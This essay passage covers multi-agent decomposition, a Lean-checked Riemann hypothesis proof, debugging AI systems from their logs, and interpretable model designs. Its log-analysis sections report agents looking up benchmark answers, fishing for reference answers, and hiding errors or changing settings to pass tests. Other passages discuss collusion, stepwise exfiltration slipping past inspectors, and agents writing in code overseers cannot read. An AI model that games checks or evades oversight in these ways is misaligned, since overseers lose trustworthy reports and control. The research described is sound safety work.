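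If 1% of handovers leave out something the next agent needs, a task with 100 handovers finishes without such an omission only about 37% of the time. Having five agents vote on each part does not help if they all read the same incomplete message, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

The Towers of Hanoi is sequential too, so being sequential doesn't by itself explain the losses in the planning game. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next call needs only the position of the disks, the last move and one fixed strategy. The difficulty of splitting a sequential task probably depends on how much context each handover has to carry. Meyerson's system also used extra computation to improve reliability, making at least three attempts per step, while the teams in Kim's experiment had to share one computation budget.

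In teams of agents, errors multiplied 17.2-fold when independent agents passed on unchecked work, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked results before combining them.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. This suggests that decomposition and capability are substitutes, since a better model gains less from a team. With only six kinds of task, though, it is hard to separate the effect of a strong model from the effect of a task that suits working alone. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting how well one will do.

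According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Kim and colleagues note that the labelling was consistent, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a version of the study that covered five systems and 150 tasks, in which agents ignored their role, repeated work or forgot what had happened earlier. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix these problems.

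Cemri and colleagues expect that better models will not be enough either, because a group of capable members can still fail if it is badly organised. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and voting on small steps to address this, much as Meyerson and colleagues did. That should help with random errors, but if the design sends a job to the wrong agent, every vote will be on the wrong job.

Work from late 2026 still finds that coordination adds substantial overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total. Token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so a larger team could still be worth the extra tokens. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how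 discussions between agents go wrong, partly so that a monitor can catch a failing discussion early. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses are harmless.

Very large teams of AI agents can succeed when there are many approaches to try and a checker can verify the result. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI systems in parallel, at a reported cost of $15 million, for its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) adds that OpenAI formulated the results entirely in Lean. The agents didn't have to persuade one another that the argument was right, because a program could check it. Nobody knows how far a single agent would have got with the same budget.

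### Proofs that a computer can check and nobody understands

Reliability is much easier to achieve with a checker that rejects every wrong step than with voting. If a model gets a step right with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts at that step on average, however long the task is. A model that is right only 10% of the time needs about ten attempts per step. Voting can fail completely at that accuracy, because a wrong answer may be more common than the right one. The checker also stops an error that the model keeps repeating, which a vote would let through.

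Lean's kernel is a checker of this kind, and it was used to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. The Lean community confirmed the result a day after its release, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented the checks. ENTER.CO reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms.

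The kernel could contain a bug, so the checkers' errors also need to be independent. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the programs that accepted the proof have also been mathematically proven unable to accept a false one.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim written at the top of a file, but as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, it cannot confirm that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, so people had to check that. The Lean communities' joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), says that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed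 that Alpöge's theorem matches that wording exactly. People therefore had to understand only one short statement and could leave the 17 million lines to the computer.

Certainty is useful even without understanding. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved a version of the hypothesis, so results that needed only this version no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

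But nobody can yet explain the proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. The Fields medallist James Maynard made the same point in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

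Some of the difficulty comes from untidy code. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge says the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team of mathematicians soon cut it to about 76,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, a reader would need about 85 working years for the original and less than five months for the short version. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he expects the argument to become much simpler still. The short version gives mathematicians a realistic chance of finding the ideas in the proof, though it is no more certain than the long one.

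Those ideas are much of what mathematicians wanted from a proof, since most already believed the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere. If it does, making it legible could lead people to further results, though Claude may be able to reuse the ideas without an explanation.

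Theoretical computer scientists, whose work also consists largely of proofs, have begun to test authors' understanding separately. STOC, one of their leading conferences, explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools now let authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For 2027, it requires a video of an author explaining each submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes covering topics such as the key ideas, the main difficulties and why the results are interesting. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk.

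The instructions require the paper to contain every claim and proof, and the video may not correct an error or supply a missing argument. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct proof is no longer enough for acceptance.

STOC's rules are partly about the value of understanding and partly a response to the number of papers. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each had about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, so they also limited each author to five papers. But they could have limited submissions without requiring a video. They want speakers who can answer questions about why a problem matters and what to try next, which a formal proof can't do.

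### Which tasks are worth splitting

Decomposition is most likely to improve a system when the task has separable parts that need little shared context, errors in different parts are independent, and checks are quick and reliable. Matching 10,000 invoices to orders comes close to meeting these conditions. A model can handle each invoice alone, a program can compare the amounts, and misreading one invoice doesn't affect the next. But if a scanner smudges every 8 into a 3, the errors are no longer independent, and voting would not reveal them.

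Translating a novel is less suited to being split into separately checked parts. The chapters are separate files, but names, jokes and tone have to match across them, and no program can tell whether a sentence reads well. A team might still save time by dividing up the chapters if it shares a glossary and has one editor read the whole book. A single capable agent with the full file is probably better for planning a court case, because every argument affects the others.

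Better models can keep more of a task in context, so there is less reason to split it, and they make fewer errors, so they need fewer votes. Sound checks stay useful longer on tasks where a single error ruins the result, because even a very accurate model will eventually make a mistake if the task is long enough.

Decomposition can also help people keep control of AI systems. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps limit what each call to a model can see and affect, and that running separate agents on each step makes collusion harder. Small models can do most of the work, which avoids some of the risks of more powerful ones. A person can also inspect any step without reading the rest.

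An inspector who approves every step may miss their combined effect. Copying a file, compressing it and sending it to an outside address could each pass as routine office work, even if together they amount to theft. In the Towers of Hanoi, people wrote the strategy and knew what it would produce. If an AI system writes the strategy, somebody has to check that too, and this check is much harder to split up because it requires seeing how the parts fit together.

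## Finding and fixing faults in systems people can read

A readable system may improve faster than an opaque one if developers can find and fix its faults sooner.

### From a fault to a better version

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds the wrong amount once in every 200 cases. A developer has to notice the errors, find the cause (say, a tool that returns prices without tax), change the tool, and confirm that the new version gets refunds right without breaking anything else.

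The process can fail at any of these points. Nobody will notice wrong refunds if the only measure is how quickly the agent closes a case. To find the cause, the developer needs an accurate record that includes it. A log would include the untaxed price, but a learned fault spread across billions of weights may leave no readable trace. Repairs are easiest in a system with separate parts, because the developer can change one without changing the rest. The last check needs a test that doesn't have the same fault.

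Suppose a readable system starts with an error rate of 12% and an opaque one with 8%. With each new version, developers remove 30% of the readable system's errors but only 10% of the opaque system's. After two versions, the readable system's error rate is 5.9% and the opaque system's is 6.5%, and the readable system keeps the lower rate from then on.

Debugging can't remove errors that come from the limits of a readable form. If these account for 4 of the 12 points, the readable system gets within about 0.6 points of the opaque one at the fifth version and then falls further behind. The argument for faster improvement therefore holds only if people can fix enough faults to make up for the errors that the readable form causes.

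### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent patients with asthma home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

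*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. The researchers still decided against using them on patients. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women had received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

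Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on the project's records of 14,199 patients. It has a graph for each of 46 facts, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and ten heat maps for pairs of facts. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and an expert could fix this by deleting or redrawing its graph. According to a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the graphs also revealed that chest pain and heart disease seemed to lower the risk. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rules about them.

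The readable model did not lose accuracy. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Readable model with graphs and heat maps | 0.858 |

The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model roughly matched them too.

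These scores don't measure the value of the repair. Because the asthma pattern is true of the records, removing it would probably lower the AUC slightly on test patients from the same hospitals. The benefit would appear only once doctors acted on the predictions, so the safer model could score lower on an ordinary benchmark. Deleting one graph may also leave some of the pattern in place, since related facts such as wheezing could carry it. The repair also depended on a reader who already knew that asthma is dangerous. An equally bad error in the graph for a poorly understood blood chemical could look reasonable to everyone.

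### A scheduling rule in readable code

Google chose a readable design for a system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are mostly idle, that processing capacity goes to waste. Google used an agent called AlphaEvolve to look for a better rule for assigning jobs. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

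Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each suitable machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when c = m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores about −9. The second machine would have been left with 18 processors and only 2 gigabytes.

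Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. Google preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and was easier for engineers to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can spot a possible fault by reading the formula, which would divide by zero for a job that needed no memory.

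Here the readable system was also the more capable one, probably because a short formula can express a good answer to this problem. The 0.7% measures only how well the rule works, so it doesn't show how much debugging time its readability saved.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee that people asked for the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover hidden constraints and find scoring that would guide it to valid solutions, and much of what they had to fix was in their own instructions.

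### What agents' logs revealed

An AI agent's log can contain its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results, but a benchmark usually reduces all this to a pass or a fail. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts at tasks. They searched many of the logs with an AI tool and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

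In eight cases, agents found a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. One ready-made agent for an airline customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its prompt, so the researchers threw out its results. Another benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if unsure, but the software around the model prompted agents to write something, so some models lost marks.

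*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 25 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks. For example, some "correct" answers broke the airline's policy, and some instructions were ambiguous. The average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks.

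Those two averages imply that the models had reliably solved less than 2% of the faulty tasks. Dropping tasks that the models almost never pass will raise the average, so the result depends on the tasks really being faulty, which the researchers checked by hand. They first looked for tasks with very low success rates, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject good work but is likely to miss tests that accept bad work.

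People reading the logs missed other faults in the same leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated the airline results from the raw records. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, a general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below an agent built for the benchmark. But the benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, and the general agent often stopped without formally ending it. The benchmark graded only 51% of the general agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all by the same rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed.

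Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass just by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general agent's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The correction is therefore stronger evidence of unequal grading than of a good general agent. It still matters to developers, who might otherwise have abandoned a general design because of a scoring fault.

The logs were also partly wrong. The benchmark's software grades an attempt by carrying out the correct actions and comparing the results, and it had saved those actions in the same list as the agent's. Liu found the software's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 cases the agent had used no tools, yet its record contained the whole correct solution. Anyone debugging the agent from these records would have looked for the fault in the wrong place, even though the records were easy to read.

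Finding a fault doesn't help much if nobody has the time or a reason to finish fixing it. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings, but as of 3 November 2026 they still hadn't corrected the numbers.

### Repairing the tasks that models learn from

A faulty test does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns whatever the test rewards. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments, the simulated workplaces and tests where models practise. Every one to three days, the developers searched the logs for suspicious patterns, such as many attempts with identical scores, and confirmed each finding in the raw records. They made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. Sixty environments had been giving the agents some form of the reference answer. One round of repairs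 was not enough, because the agents often found another way to get an answer after the developers blocked the first.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar process in which AI did much of the reading. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an AI auditor read the logs and judged each solution for itself. The tests were probably incomplete if they had passed a solution the auditor judged wrong, and too strict if they had failed one it judged right.

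The agents' written reasoning helped to explain their actions. One agent was supposed to fix a software bug. It wrote that it would check for "a more recent fix", then installed a newer version of the software and read the repaired code. Installing software is routine, but the reasoning made it clear that the agent was looking for the answer.

Xiaomi's developers also had an agent look for weaknesses in the environments before training. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing. During the final training run, detected cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though this excludes any cheating the auditors missed. The developers also cancelled the reward for confirmed cheating, which could make a model's reasoning less candid if confirmation depends on what the model writes about its intentions.

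To measure how much the repairs improved a model, developers would have to train a second copy in the unrepaired environments, which is expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a smaller experiment that comes fairly close to this comparison. The developers trained a model with and without an AI grader that read all the attempts at a task together, cancelled rewards for cheating and favoured better-made solutions. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the model had difficulty improving further. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising through step 52. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors or changed settings to pass the tests.

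Reading the attempts helped in this case, but the experiment combined several uses of what the grader read. It also changed the feedback during training and did not test whether developers could diagnose a fault and fix it in the next version. GEPA, which successfully improved instructions using written records, provides similar evidence, and its reader was also an AI.

The claim that legible systems improve faster rests mostly on individual cases. These probably make debugging look more productive than it is, because people are more likely to write about a fault they found than about a month of reading that turned up nothing. A direct test would give two teams of developers the same faulty system, provide full logs to one team and only scores to the other, and compare their next versions after equal time, but such controlled comparisons are scarce.

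### Why explanations may not improve decisions

A developer can spend days on one fault and benefit from the repair in every later version, while someone using an AI's advice may have a minute to decide whether a single answer is right. Far more experiments have tested whether AI helps people in the second situation than in the first.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to either result.

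One reason is that an explanation can make people accept advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose that an AI is right a of the time, a person working alone is right q of the time, and the person accepts a share f of the AI's answers regardless of whether they are right. If the person's own accuracy is the same on every kind of question, the team's accuracy is

f × a + (1 − f) × q

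This is a weighted average of a and q, so it can't be higher than both. A more persuasive explanation raises f, which leaves accuracy unchanged if the AI and the person are equally accurate and lowers it if the AI is less accurate than the person.

To be right more often than the AI alone, the person has to reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The table shows three invented cases in which the AI alone is right 80% of the time and the person alone 50%.

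| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Exposes errors | 90% | 40% | 82% |

Two tasks from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People would have got the same combined result by accepting about 78% of the AI's answers at random. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

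The evidence on newer systems is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

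That analysis was exploratory and compared different experiments, so the larger gain may be due to some other difference between them. Even if explanations caused the gain, they may have done so only by making people follow a stronger system more often, as in the second row of the table. To find out, researchers would need to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. A reader can verify a quoted line in a contract in seconds, but a fluent paragraph about why a review "feels fake" offers little to check. Fluent reasoning can also misrepresent how the system reached its answer.

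### When AI does the debugging

People can't read most of what AI systems now write. The logs that Kapoor and colleagues collected contain about 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person around 60 working years to read. A single step of Xiaomi's training run produced 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. At this scale, AI has to do most of the reading, which costs money. Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, or about $330,000.

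Critics object that an AI reader may be as unreliable as the agents it checks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They still want people to label a separate sample of logs so developers can measure the AI reader's mistakes.

People can use logs to find faults only if they can follow them, and text that suits an AI reader may not suit people. For example, small models made good use of DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, while people found such traces tiring. If agents came to write in a compressed code that only other AI systems understood, AI debuggers could still find faults, and the next version could still be more capable. People could measure the improvement, but they would lose some control because they could not tell whether a debugger had described a fault correctly or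 overlooked a worse one.

An AI debugger may be especially likely to miss faults that it shares with the system it checks. For some office tasks, Xiaomi graded its model with a version of the same model from before reinforcement learning. If that version treated looking up an answer as acceptable, it would probably not have marked the behaviour as cheating.

Developers can guard against this by using an auditor from a different family of models, although it may still make some of the same mistakes. They can also ask the auditor to quote the lines that contain each fault and propose a repair. A person can then check twenty lines and a small code change without reading a billion tokens. Someone still has to read a sample of the logs the auditor passed to look for faults it didn't report.

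## Models whose internal workings are built to be readable

Some researchers try to build models whose calculations people can read. A log records what a system did, and often what it wrote about its reasons, but not the calculation behind each choice. Making that calculation readable would help people find faults, but it may also restrict what a model can compute.

### Rudin's argument

Hospitals and courts already use opaque models, and developers often add a tool that explains each decision afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead use models people can read.

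The logical part of the objection is that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would itself be a readable model, and could replace the opaque one. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains a decision that the opaque model didn't make.

Rudin argues that readable models are often no less accurate than other models on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income). Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and some of them may be readable.

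Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past loans. An opaque model predicts 880 outcomes correctly. A short scoring system, which adds up points for missed payments and existing debt, predicts 876. The two disagree on 60 loans, of which the opaque model gets 32 right and the scoring system 28. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least four would still appear in about 70% of such tests, so the bank has almost no evidence that the opaque model is better.

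Other models would do about as well. If most borrowers who miss payments also run up overdrafts, a model can use either fact and make nearly the same predictions. Researchers call the set of near-equal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

If the opaque model has the lowest error and ε is one percentage point, the bank's set contains every model that gets at least 870 loans right.

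The larger this set of similarly accurate models is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. Suppose one model in a million is readable and readability has nothing to do with accuracy. A set of ten million models would contain about ten readable ones, while a set of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of containing any. Real models with similar accuracy resemble one another, so the actual odds could be quite different, but the size of the set still matters.

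The set is probably large when luck affects the outcome. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on whether they later lose their job, which the data doesn't record, so no model can be much more accurate than the rest. In face recognition, by contrast, the image nearly always contains the right answer, and a model that uses all the detail can be far more accurate than a short list of rules. Rudin's argument suits data like the pneumonia records, on which the readable model did as well as the opaque ones.

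Even in a large set, the readable model may be impractical to find, because the search can take far more computation than training an opaque one. Rudin also counts the benefits of being able to read the model later. A loan officer who reads the points system might notice that it treats a missing payment history as a perfect one. The bank can then correct the data and train a better model, so comparing only the first versions may understate what a readable design can achieve.

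Equally accurate models can also give contradictory reasons for the same decision, according to research cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026). One of the bank's models might refuse an applicant because of missed payments and another because of overdrafts. If the models are readable, choosing between them is still somewhat arbitrary, but the bank can at least see which reason its chosen model uses.

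### Building concepts into a language model

The argument about tables doesn't carry over directly to language. A token doesn't have a fixed meaning the way an age column does, and no short points system can write an essay. Developers also test language models on so many tokens that they can measure differences far too small to detect on 1,000 loans. A readable language model therefore has to be about as good as an opaque one even when tested at that scale.

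Madsen and colleagues, who work as the Guide Labs Team, make one part of the network readable instead of the whole. They developed the model that they evaluate, called Steerling-8B, in four main steps:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, which range from broad themes such as politics to narrow topics and tones of voice. They then trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.
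2. An ordinary stack of layers turns the text into a list of numbers, h, for each position.
3. A concept module estimates how strongly each labelled concept is present. It multiplies each strength by a list of numbers that the model has learned for that concept, and adds up the results to get k. It does the same with a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, which the model forms for itself, to get u. Whatever is left over is the residual, r = h − k − u.
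4. The model scores each possible token y by comparing these parts with w, the token's own list of numbers:

score(y) = k·w + u·w + r·w

Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much the concept of Mediterranean cuisine raised the score of "olive". The user can also change the output by strengthening or suppressing a concept, without retraining the model.

By definition, k, u and r always add up to h, so the split doesn't limit what the finished model can compute. This may be one reason why the method reduces capability only slightly. Training does constrain the model, because the developers sometimes delete the residual and penalise concept estimates that don't match the labels.

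The layers that produce h are also as opaque as those in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of Steerling. Someone might learn that a "tax avoidance" concept led to a piece of advice, but not why the earlier layers activated that concept.

### What the concepts cost

To measure the cost, the team trained small models with and without the concept module on the same data, over a range of about 1,000 times in computation. They did this for autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, and for diffusion models, which fill in several hidden tokens together. For each kind, they fitted the lowest loss L at each computing budget C to a curve of the form

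L = a × C^α

Adding concepts changed the exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 in the autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as computation grows. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, these differences would reduce the concept models' loss relative to ordinary models by about 7% and 12%, respectively.

If the trends continued, the concept models would eventually beat the ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues don't expect the slopes to stay so steep. The concept module has about the same number of concepts at every model size, so it takes up 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of an 8-billion-parameter one. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale.

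The team describes the result as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. That offset is in the exponent, which describes how the gap changes with computation, not how large it is. The experiments are good evidence that the gap doesn't widen over the range they cover, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which use far more computation.

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of legibility on performance, because Steerling also uses a diffusion design and had less training, and the comparison doesn't include an otherwise identical model without concepts. Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 forecast from the small models. This 0.11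 difference is a forecasting error, so it doesn't measure the gap between Steerling and an ordinary model either.

### Whether the concepts become clearer

More surprisingly, the team claims that the models became easier to interpret as they grew. All four of its measures improved with more computation. Larger models detected concepts better and kept labelled and unlabelled concepts more separate. With more training text, the tokens associated with each concept became closer to its description.

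In Steerling, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts contributed 1 point, unlabelled concepts 6 and the residual 1, the figure would be 87.5%, even though a person could name the source of only an eighth of the total.

Steerling's error in detecting concepts is also hard to judge. It averages about 0.002 over all the labelled concepts, but nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of 33,000 concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003.

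A language model rated the match between concepts and their associated tokens at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. This suggests that many of the labels are meaningful, but they may be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage and train against it, because a user who suppressed such a concept might change more than they intended.

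### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make more of the calculation readable. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every unit in a layer connects to many others, so tracing one calculation soon involves thousands of paths. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit has only a few inputs to trace.

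The researchers find the part of a model that performs a simple task by removing units until they have the smallest set that can still do it, which they call a circuit. In code, for instance, a circuit might record whether a single or double quotation mark opened a piece of text, then use the same mark to close it. On average across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss.

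When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply. This makes it less likely that they had found a spare mechanism that the model does not normally use. However, more accurate circuits needed more connections, so a reader has to choose between a simple account and a complete one.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, unlike those in dense models, where one weight can do different things in many circuits. The study also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share less informative. If 99% of the weights were zero and people could explain a third of the rest, over 99% of all weights would count as interpretable, even though two-thirds of the nonzero weights would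 remain unexplained.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser, by removing more of its connections, made its circuits simpler but made it worse at predicting text. Larger models achieved better combinations of capability and simplicity, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also inefficient, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block do little to speed them up.

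Even if a larger sparse model could match a smaller dense one on both capability and circuit simplicity, developers could still have to give up some capability for simpler circuits at any given size. A developer with a fixed budget can't always afford the larger model, and this tradeoff matters most to companies that already train the biggest models they can.

Sparse models might be useful without replacing dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained some alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal numbers. Researchers could then study a circuit in the sparse model and test the corresponding change in the dense one. The dense model would keep its capability, but Rudin's objection would apply again. The explanation would come from a different model and could be wrong about the one people use.

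The two methods suggest that the loss of capability depends on how much of the network has to be readable. Steerling makes the last step readable with little apparent loss, while weight sparsity makes the path through the layers readable and reduces capability much more.

### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

Developers may not need to constrain models to make them readable if people can learn to read ordinary networks. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this is easier than most of the field had believed.

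Neurons are the individual units inside a network's layers. For each token, a neuron produces a number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the model's internal state. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit to study because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

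Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks he misread it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons usually grow from one idea into related ones.

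The image model also provides some evidence that legibility and capability can improve together. When Cammarata first studied it, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He later retrained the model at the same size and on the same amount of data, but with ordinary design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, not to make them legible. He then found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

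Anthropic changed a network's design to make its neurons easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a meaning rose from 35% to 60% without a loss of performance. But the change may have made other features harder to see, which would offset some of the gain in legibility.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

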